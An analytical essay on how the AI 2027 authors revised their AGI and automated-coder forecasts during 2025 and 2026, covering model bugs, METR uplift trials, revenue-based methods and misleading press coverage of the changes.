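Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to December 2030. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025. Neither was responding to a condition he had stated in advance. Lifland's moves mostly followed changes to his own models, while Kokotajlo's biggest single step came after a conversation with another forecaster. The table is based mainly on the forecast history that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, and lists the best-fitting verdict for each move.

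| Date | Forecaster | AGI median | Reason given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | No change since late 2022 | – |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument | Model changed |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031, down from 2032 | Early dates from the AI 2027 timelines model | Model changed |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and "downlift" | Model changed |
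| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt | Other people's views followed |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | About 2030 | Events running slower than the scenario | Evidence followed without a prior condition |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model | Model changed |
| By November 2025 | Larsen | 2033, up from 2031 | None in the project's history, which covers only the other two | None possible |
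| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | The finished AI Futures Model | Model changed |

Some of the smaller shifts may not reflect a real change of mind. The project plots a forecast that names only a year at the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's move from "end of 2029" to "around 2030" looks like a six-month delay, though his view may hardly have changed. The reasons for the shifts are also unevenly documented. Kokotajlo's mostly come from his posts at the time, while Lifland wrote down several of his in January 2026 and admitted that he had forgotten why he moved his dates in mid-2024.

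### The benchmarks-and-gaps argument

Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, the set of AI research engineering tasks. They listed what such an AI would still be unable to do at a real AI company, in order of difficulty, and estimated how many months of progress each missing ability would take at the 2024 pace. These are the median estimates of Lifland and Jurkovic and of forecasters at FutureSearch.

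| What AI must learn to do after saturating RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects in small codebases, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| The same in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| The same from vague instructions, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialized work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
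| All of this at superhuman speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Extrapolating a benchmark to human level and stopping there leaves out everything in this table, which is why the argument made Kokotajlo's forecast later. When he moved to 2028 in February, he said the argument had convinced him, but probably only because events such as the "pretraining slowdown" had already shaped his intuitions. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and by then many people thought that scaling it up was yielding less than it used to. So some evidence about AI contributed to his move, but he had not said beforehand that it would change his forecast.

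The same model had the opposite effect on Lifland. His forecast was 2035 in mid-2024. He moved it to 2032 that December because early versions of the model gave earlier dates, and AI scored higher on RE-Bench, than he had expected. The following April he moved it to 2031. The two men's forecasts were about eight years apart in mid-2024 and three years apart when they published AI 2027. Both had moved toward the output of one model, so their closer agreement was little extra evidence that the model was right.

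Lifland didn't fully trust the model either. His versions of the two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, partly because the model might be mistaken or incomplete. He then added a year for the step from superhuman coder to AGI.

### Errors in the April model

Lifland's first round of corrections is dated 7 May 2025 and went online in June. He credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of them. The corrections moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 for the simpler time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

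In the second method, better treatment of diminishing returns to research added eight months to the forecast. New assumptions about how fast the research workforce would grow added four months, and new assumptions about growth in computing power added two. Raising the estimated share of AI progress that comes from software subtracted three months. None of these changes was a response to a new AI system doing better or worse than expected.

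On 19 June, titotal (2025), a blogger and computational physicist, published a much longer critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He had written most of it before seeing the May update, but thought most of his objections still applied.

One objection was to the superexponential curve, which, as calculated earlier, reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts. titotal cites a Reddit user who reran the simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. Since the model gives such an early date even for an AI with almost no ability, much of its forecast must come from the shape of the curve.

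Jurkovic's most consequential objection was about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. He ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research was going about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but he guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to their supplement describing a bug that would produce this kind of mismatch. Suppose AI now makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Let x be the share of the distance to that coder which AI has covered. They meant to let the excess over 1 grow exponentially:

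v = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ˣ

Their code instead applied the growth to the whole multiplier:

v = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ˣ

Both formulas give 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, so checking the endpoints would not catch the mistake. But the second formula rises much faster early on and, unlike the intended one, falls below 1 when extended into the past.

The size of the error is easy to work out for Lifland's 42.5 months of remaining progress. The model assumes that algorithms account for half of AI progress and that AI doesn't speed up the other half, which comes from more computing power. The overall pace is therefore (1 + v)/2, and the time needed is

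42.5 × ∫₀¹ 2 / (1 + v) dx months

| Formula | Speed-up of algorithmic progress at the halfway point | Time to cover 42.5 months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| As coded | 3.06 | 22 months |
| As intended | 1.87 | 28 months |
| No speed-up | 1 | 42.5 months |

This calculation uses single values where the real model draws thousands of combinations, and it leaves out the wait for RE-Bench saturation. Using the full simulation, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug had made the median about nine months too early. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* also gives about nine months for the main correction the critique prompted, which is presumably the fix for this bug. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

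He also found some problems with the presentation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used saturation dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, which Lifland said the curve had "informed". Members of the team shared a chart from the AI 2027 website as a guide to how new AI systems compared with the forecast, but the chart didn't come from the model. It also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland checked the chart against simulations that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it didn't represent them.

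The two sides still disagreed about whether anyone should publish such a model. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. He concluded that adding more parameters, most of them guesses, could only give a false sense of precision. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that any forecast of AGI needs judgement about things nobody has measured, and that writing the guesses down at least lets other people criticize them. The bug is a good argument for publishing, since titotal could find its effects only because they had published the code. But it also supports his complaint that they hadn't tested the model against past data, which would have revealed the problem before publication.

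Lifland and Kokotajlo first said the critique wouldn't significantly change their overall median. Lifland later amended the reply to say that it plausibly would. By July his AGI median had moved two years later, to 2033. He attributed the delay to Johnson's corrections, titotal's corrections and "downlift", but has not said how much each contributed.

### METR's developer trial

"Downlift" means that AI assistance makes people slower. METR found this effect in a randomized trial it published in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

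The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, which is a coding uplift of about 0.84. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This casts doubt on developers' own estimates of uplift, including those from inside AI companies.

The trial deserved some weight in Lifland's forecast, because the April model assumed that AI was already speeding up research. If the speed-up is smaller than assumed, AI has to improve more before it contributes much to its own development. But the trial's 16 participants were working in code they knew extremely well, so they don't represent an AI company's staff well. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. AI has less to offer people who know the code that well, and a newcomer to the same project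 might have gained a lot from it.

This part of the July revision followed evidence, but no condition for it had been set beforehand. The supplement gave a number for the present speed-up, but calling that an implied condition seems too generous to me. The number was for algorithmic progress at AI companies, and nobody had said in advance how a trial of open-source developers should change it.

The evidence that AI slowed developers down was also soon out of date. The AI Futures Project later cited a METR study that found developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. It thought even this was too low, because the developers who gain the most from AI tend to stay out of such studies or withhold the tasks where it would help them most. Lifland's July update could still have been rational, since he could only use the results that existed. But AI tools had changed between the studies, and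 a forecaster who moved their dates later because of the slowdown should have been ready to move them back when it disappeared.

### Greenblatt, GPT-5 and a slower year

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August 2025. He said he had just had a good conversation about timelines with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's view but had somewhat different numbers. He was probably referring to the argument in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

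Greenblatt had thought it quite plausible that AI would progress unusually fast in 2025, but it hadn't. He now thought AI was unlikely to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Even if it did, he doubted that companies could fully automate AI research from there in the time left. He concluded that most of the remaining ways to automate AI research before 2028 required a breakthrough large enough to push progress above the trend.

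To reach one month by January 2028, the time horizon would have to double every 3.6 months from March 2025, faster than Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate of 4.5 months. They count a month of work as 160 hours, which is 640 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes, or 9.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, and without any acceleration, the time horizon would reach a month in about September 2028.

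Greenblatt thought the year's results also gave some reason to trust METR's trend and its fairly fast doubling time, and that this could raise the chance of full automation by 2033. But he didn't think this outweighed the absence of surprisingly fast progress. These views are consistent because a year of steady progress makes both a very early date and a long stall less likely. How far the median should move depends on how much probability the forecaster had put on each.

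Greenblatt therefore changed his forecast because of evidence. Kokotajlo presumably knew the same public results before the two talked, but he credited their conversation for his own change, so he was at least partly following Greenblatt.

In November Kokotajlo gave a more direct reason. He wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his timelines were now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", a tiny move. This was a sensible reason, but it wasn't a condition declared in advance, because the team's rule for turning a slower pace into a later date came only in 2026.

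### The AI Futures Model

The single model that replaced the two April models at the end of December has three stages. In the first, AI companies add computing power and improve their software, METR's time horizon grows, and AI does more of the coding until it qualifies as an Automated Coder. In the second, AI also takes over the work that needs research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, it progresses from there to superintelligence.

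The April timelines model and its takeoff companion had treated these stages separately. Lifland and Jurkovic chose one research speed-up for the present and another for when the superhuman coder arrived, and used a formula for the years between. The new model calculates the speed-up from the share of coding that AI can do and the extent to which faster coding speeds up research.

The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model had, and the authors attributed much of the difference to a lower speed-up before full automation. An effect of that size is believable, because when titotal looked at Lifland's original simulation with the speed-up removed entirely, the median for a superhuman coder came out four years later. The speed-up was one of the most important assumptions in the April forecast, and the authors lowered it mainly because they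 had thought harder about how research works.

The assumed time horizon requirement also rose. In April, Lifland had thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% time horizon of 10 years of work. The supplement to the new model gave 125 years for an Automated Coder, even though that milestone is easier to meet. The increase amounts to 3.6 more doublings. With the April model's central doubling time, they add about 16 months if growth is steady, but less than three months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

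Readers questioned the model in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One pointed out that METR tests AI with fairly basic supporting software, so an AI with better tools might automate coding at a shorter measured time horizon. An author replied that METR had since compared several setups and seemed more confident in its results, but that lowering the required time horizon a little would be reasonable.

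Another commenter raised a deeper objection. He argued that people learn research taste by running experiments, and that what they learn becomes less useful as the field moves on. If so, AI can't acquire much better taste just by thinking faster or running more copies, because it needs new experiments to learn from. An author answered that adding this to the model probably wouldn't change the results much. The commenter disagreed because he thought the model's rapid takeoff depended almost entirely on taste improving. If he is right, the second and third stages should be slower, but the date of the Automated Coder might not change much.

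Lifland clearly moved to 2035 because of the new model, since he cited its intermediate results. The model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuitions about where things were headed, but he decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly went with the model. His move to December 2030 therefore shows very little about what he had seen AI do that autumn.

### How the press reported the change

Newspapers made the change look larger and simpler than it was. *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, in the Irish Examiner, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The Guardian ran a nearly identical headline. The Irish Examiner article did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, but it still compared the old mode with a different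 kind of estimate.

Comparing the most likely year (the mode) in one forecast with the median in another can be misleading, as the May corrections show. Before them, the benchmarks-and-gaps model's most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2027, and its median was December 2028. Afterwards, 2027 and 2028 were about tied as the most likely year, and the median was March 2030. The median had moved 15 months and the mode had barely moved, but comparing the old mode with the new median would have suggested a delay of more than two and a half years.

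According to the AI Futures Project, the newer figure in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror was the date the model gave with every parameter at its median. The papers also presented that date as Kokotajlo's, though the website used Lifland's parameters by default and said so. The team switched the default to Kokotajlo's parameters after the articles appeared. The Washington Post also compared the 2027 mode with medians Kokotajlo had given in a tweet.

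On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later between the publication of AI 2027 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later. The gap newspapers reported, from 2027 to the early 2030s, happens to be close to the three-to-five-year change in the model's output. The forecasters moved less than their model because they had never fully believed the old version of it.

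A reader who followed the project closely made the same mistake as the journalists. He took the headline of the December announcement to be "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031", and said he trusted the team less as a result.

The Irish Examiner's article also quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, who said that people were pushing their timelines back as they realized how uneven AI's abilities were, and that real-world inertia would delay complete societal change. Those may be good reasons for a later forecast, and the second is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument. But Kokotajlo and Lifland hadn't given inertia as a reason for any of their moves. A reader could easily have concluded that the AI 2027 authors were starting to accept the normal-technology view, when much of the change was in their estimate of how much a half-automated AI company speeds itself up.

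## Why the AI 2027 authors moved their dates earlier in April and August 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. METR's measurements explain a large part of the April revision. In August their dates moved slightly earlier again, but the bigger change was that they replaced one forecasting method with another.

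### The April revision

The AI Futures Project gave four main reasons. It switched to the new version of METR's tests, Time Horizon 1.1. It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years of work to one.

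The first three reasons overlap. The estimated doubling time fell partly because METR's new tests gave a faster trend than the old ones, partly because new models kept up the fast growth seen since 2024, and partly because the team looked again at data it already had. Of these, only the new models are a development in AI itself. The team didn't publish how much each reason contributed.

In its December reply about Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, the team had committed to including new models. It then added their results, and its dates moved earlier, in line with the data.

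Kokotajlo's lower requirement is harder to assess because he used Opus 4.6 twice in his forecast. It added a point to METR's trend, and its "impressiveness" was also his reason for lowering the level that the trend has to reach. Both uses could be justified if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its time horizon suggested, since an AI might then be able to replace software engineers at a shorter time horizon than he had thought. But that would mean he was impressed by something that METR's tests miss, and the team didn't describe what it was.

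### How much was measurement?

A simplified calculation shows how much each change could have contributed to Kokotajlo's move. Suppose AI starts with an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours and the doubling time stays constant. Reaching three years of work, or 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings because it is 4,000 times as long. Those doublings take 66 months at 5.5 months each but 48 months at 4 months each, so the shorter doubling time saves 18 months. Cutting the requirement to 2,000 hours then removes 1.6 doublings and saves about 6 more months.

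If Kokotajlo had cut the requirement first, the same 1.6 doublings would have taken 5.5 months each, so the cut would have saved almost 9 months and the shorter doubling time less than 16. The total is 24 months either way, but his judgement about Opus 4.6 accounts for more than a third of it in this order and a quarter in the other. Neither order is the right one, so it is meaningless to say that "a quarter of the revision was judgement" without giving the order. Averaging the two orders gives about 7.5 months for the lower requirement and 17 for the shorter doubling time.

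The real model doesn't have a constant doubling time. If it did, 66 months from early 2026 would have put Kokotajlo's old median in mid-2031, not late 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the superexponential case from April 2025, the original forecast is 39 months. The shorter doubling time cuts that to 29 months, and the lower requirement cuts it to 27. The total saving is about 13 months, only 2 of which come from the lower requirement. Kokotajlo's median actually moved by about a year and a half, which is between the savings in the two versions. The full model also includes AI's help with research and slower growth in computing power, so neither version shows how much each change contributed to his move.

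Lifland moved his median about as far as Kokotajlo, but the team listed no cut in the time horizon he requires. If he still used the 125 years in the model's December documentation, the time horizon had to double about 17 times from 1.5 hours. Shortening each doubling by a month saves about 17 months, which is close to his actual move. So the shorter doubling time alone could have produced a revision of this size, at least for someone who thinks AI has a long way to go.

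In April the team still considered the time horizon the best single piece of evidence about automated coding. But it also mentioned a possibly bigger change outside the benchmarks, in revenue, which wasn't yet an input to its forecasting model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) also provided a check that didn't rely on the authors' model. It compared events with the scenario and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

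OpenAI's valuation is a rough example of how to compare actual progress with the scenario's. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's reached that level in October. Growth that was predicted to take about two months took about six, so the actual pace was roughly a third of the predicted one.

The overall figure depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave between 58% and 66%. Taking all 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably preferred the lower figures, even though they made the scenario look worse, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

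| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within about 2 months of each other |
| 80% time horizon | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction |
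| AI's speed-up of software research | Late 2025 was about where the authors had thought early 2025 was |

The time horizon has two scores because of the chart error that titotal found. METR's results were slightly ahead of schedule compared with a central run of the April 2025 model, but a third slower than the mistaken curve the team had shared.

The poor score for AI's speed-up of research is also ambiguous. The AI Futures Project told a reader it had set the starting value too high because METR hadn't yet published its finding that AI slowed developers down. The speed-up grew a good deal during 2025, but from a lower level, so the team thought the grade was arguably too harsh. The forecast still missed, because AI companies hadn't reached the level the scenario specified, but the miss is weaker evidence about how fast AI is progressing.

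By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, up from 65%, but it had changed what it graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on schedule. It also scored public and internal AI systems separately for their effect on research. Removing the old benchmarks was reasonable, because they are a poor measure of the current pace. But without a score for the original list, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from faster AI progress.

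The scenario's chapter for early 2026 was called "Coding Automation", and the team considered it very accurate. The chapter for mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects and gave priority to computing power, which hadn't happened as far as the team knew. The leading company was also secure against cybercriminals and disgruntled employees, a standard the team thought Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't met. The largest numerical error was about public opinion. The survey the team had chosen showed no rise in how much people cared about AI, and the team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure.

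The date implied by a given pace also depends on whether the forecast allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff. In February, a pace of 65% put the start of the takeoff in late 2027, but Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to mid-2028 after making this allowance. The August estimate of an AC in mid-2027, at a pace of 75%, appears to come from simple division without the allowance, which would presumably have made that date several months later too.

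### Uplift and revenue

In August the authors stopped relying only on the time horizon, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder (AC) needs and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate.

Their new favorite was coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolated the part above 1. If that part doubles every *d* months, the time until an AC arrives is

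*d* × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's inputs are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. With these inputs, AC arrives 21 months after August 2026, in about May 2028. Each row after the first in the next table changes one of his inputs.

| Input | Months until AC |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift at AC is 32, the full model's median | 25 |
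| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 |

The requirement matters much less than it did for the time horizon, which is an advantage because the requirement is the hardest thing to know in advance. The present uplift now matters most, which is better in principle because researchers can study it today.

The authors' other new method uses the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer. They compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so tenfold revenue growth should take about 13 months. The authors expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a current rate of 5 to 7 times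 a year, at which tenfold growth takes 14 to 17 months. They then had to guess how much revenue a company would be earning when it achieved an AC.

Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on much more than what AI can do. A company can raise it by improving its margins or by moving computing power from research to serving customers. The authors acknowledged both problems and tried to allow for them when they chose their numbers.

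The authors were surprised that the three methods, based on uplift, revenue and the time horizon, gave very similar dates. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result, and said that he had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give. The agreement is therefore some evidence for the dates, but weaker than agreement between three independent forecasters, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and each method uses the same forecasts of computing power and software progress. The authors conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own inputs for it.

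Other changes to the model mostly affected what happens after an AC. The team now allowed for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland moved the other way on research taste after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. The team also allowed for the possibility that AI was already speeding up its own development, since assuming otherwise would have made the predicted dates too early.

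### How good are the uplift figures?

Kokotajlo treated a 1.04x speed-up as something like a lower bound for the present uplift from AI. The figure comes from METR's second randomized trial, which started in August 2025 with 57 open-source developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% (a speed-up of about 1.2x) for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% (about 1.04x) for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI slowed developers down.

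METR considered these results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and thought they were probably too low because keen AI users stayed away or withheld tasks. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

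The highest figure came from Anthropic, whose April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a geometric mean of about 4 for its technical staff's estimates of their productivity gain. Anthropic didn't publish the question it had asked them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why the wording matters. An employee might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is as useful as having everyone at the company work four times as fast at everything. The first is much easier to achieve, because people with AI take on many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

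Greenblatt guessed that the true figure in the second sense was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He said that if he came to believe the figure was 4, his median for an AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. The present uplift doesn't determine the date by itself. With an uplift of 1.75, Kokotajlo's formula gives an AC in 23 months, about half as long as Greenblatt expected.

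METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found that their estimates of AI's effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. The median respondent estimated that AI had tripled their speed, but when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times. Kokotajlo's formula gives a time to an AC of 16 to 28 months, depending on which of these answers is used as the present uplift.

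Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and real gains in its first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind.

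The doubling time also has problems. The authors took it mainly from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, or about 3.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about two months. They lengthened that estimate to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They argued that employees' exaggeration would cancel out unless it had been growing.

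That would be more convincing if the surveys were comparable. The first figure is a median for employees chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from what METR describes as a poll of 130 people on Slack. The calculation is also very sensitive to the first figure, because that figure is close to 1. If its true value was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the corrected doubling time would be almost five months instead of 3.5.

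Kokotajlo chose the same figure, five months, but for a different reason. He was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied. Without that adjustment, his simple calculation would have put the AC about six months earlier.

METR's larger survey supports a longer doubling time still. Respondents' median estimate of their own gain was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, which implies that the part above 1 doubles about every seven months and that an AC is 29 months away. But their median forecast for March 2027 was only 2.5, which implies a doubling about every 20 months and an AC in seven years. The respondents are no better placed than Kokotajlo to predict next year's AI, but they don't expect the fast trend in their own reports to continue.

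Measured output is a partial check on what people say. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated from this that researchers' total output has risen by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. His estimate assumes that they spent half their time coding before AI, and that code and other work combine according to a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics.

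Kwa settled on 2.5 because AI-written code may be longer than necessary and some of it may barely be worth writing. If it is 1.83 times as long, as a rough estimate from METR's first trial suggests, the gain falls to around 2. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions, but his estimate makes an uplift of 1.04 at Anthropic look very implausible. There is also another ambiguity, because in Kwa's simplest case coding itself has become eight times as fast, which would put an AC only seven months away in Kokotajlo's formula.

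### Forecasts without a slowdown

Also in August, the team decided that all its forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without any deliberate slowdown. The model's documentation had implied that the forecasters allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought about such delays much, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

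Assuming that nobody slows down can change a forecast a lot. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time in August, gave an AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 on that assumption. If, for illustration, there were a one-in-six chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, his probability for the actual world would be five sixths of 60%, or 50%. His median for the actual world would then be January 2030, and his median assuming no slowdown would be earlier, even though his views about AI were the same.

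So the difference between an August median and an earlier one may not come entirely from news about AI. A forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would get an earlier date just by dropping that allowance. The team didn't say which of its earlier forecasts included an allowance, or how large it was. Since the August dates moved only slightly, even a modest allowance could be bigger than the whole revision.

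The new rule makes the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, because that person needs to know what would happen without a slowdown. It also makes the forecasts harder to check. A reader can account for a two-month pause by adding two months to the date, but if a government restricts the largest training runs for years, nobody will know when an AC would otherwise have arrived.

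### Was it sound to replace the signpost?

The two revisions had several causes, which deserve different verdicts.

| Date | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| April | METR results for new models | Condition met and followed |
| April | METR's new tests, and another look at old data | Model or definition changed |
| April | Kokotajlo's lower time horizon requirement | Evidence followed without a prior condition |
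| August | Uplift and revenue added | Model or definition changed |
| August | Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for uplift | Other people's views followed, in part |
| August | Kokotajlo's AC date one month earlier because of the scenario's pace | Condition met and followed, in part |
| August | Forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown | Model or definition changed |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had set out a rule for stretching the scenario's remaining dates based on the pace of events so far. In August the rule pointed to mid-2027, but Kokotajlo treated that as one consideration among several and moved his date by only one month.

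The authors don't seem to have replaced the time horizon as a signpost to escape an unwelcome result. It had been growing quickly, which supported their view, and it still gave nearly the same date as uplift and revenue. Both of their objections to it were also old. Lifland and Jurkovic had disagreed enormously about the required time horizon in April 2025, and Kokotajlo had said in December that uplift would be better if the data existed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo named uplift and revenue among the things they would track during 2026.

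The public-opinion measure is a more doubtful case, because the authors began to question it only after it had counted against their predictions. They were right to keep it in their grading even after they stopped trusting it.

Outsiders can check less of the forecast after the switch. Anyone can look up a METR time horizon, but the inputs for uplift include an unpublished survey question and a private estimate by Greenblatt. Each author also now chooses how much weight to give the three methods. If time horizons stall next year while employees report ever larger gains, the authors could shift more weight to uplift and keep their dates, and they might have good reasons to do so. Their website still lets visitors run the model on the time horizon alone to see what the old measure implies. The authors could go further by fixing their weights for a year at a time and publishing the date from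 each method in every update.

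## The November 2026 revision after METR's report on Anthropic

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors all expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest single reason the post gave for the change was a report METR had published five days earlier, after an investigation inside Anthropic.

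### What METR could see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though some especially sensitive topics were off limits.

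METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence.

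Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions also meant that the company under investigation decided how much of the case outsiders could examine.

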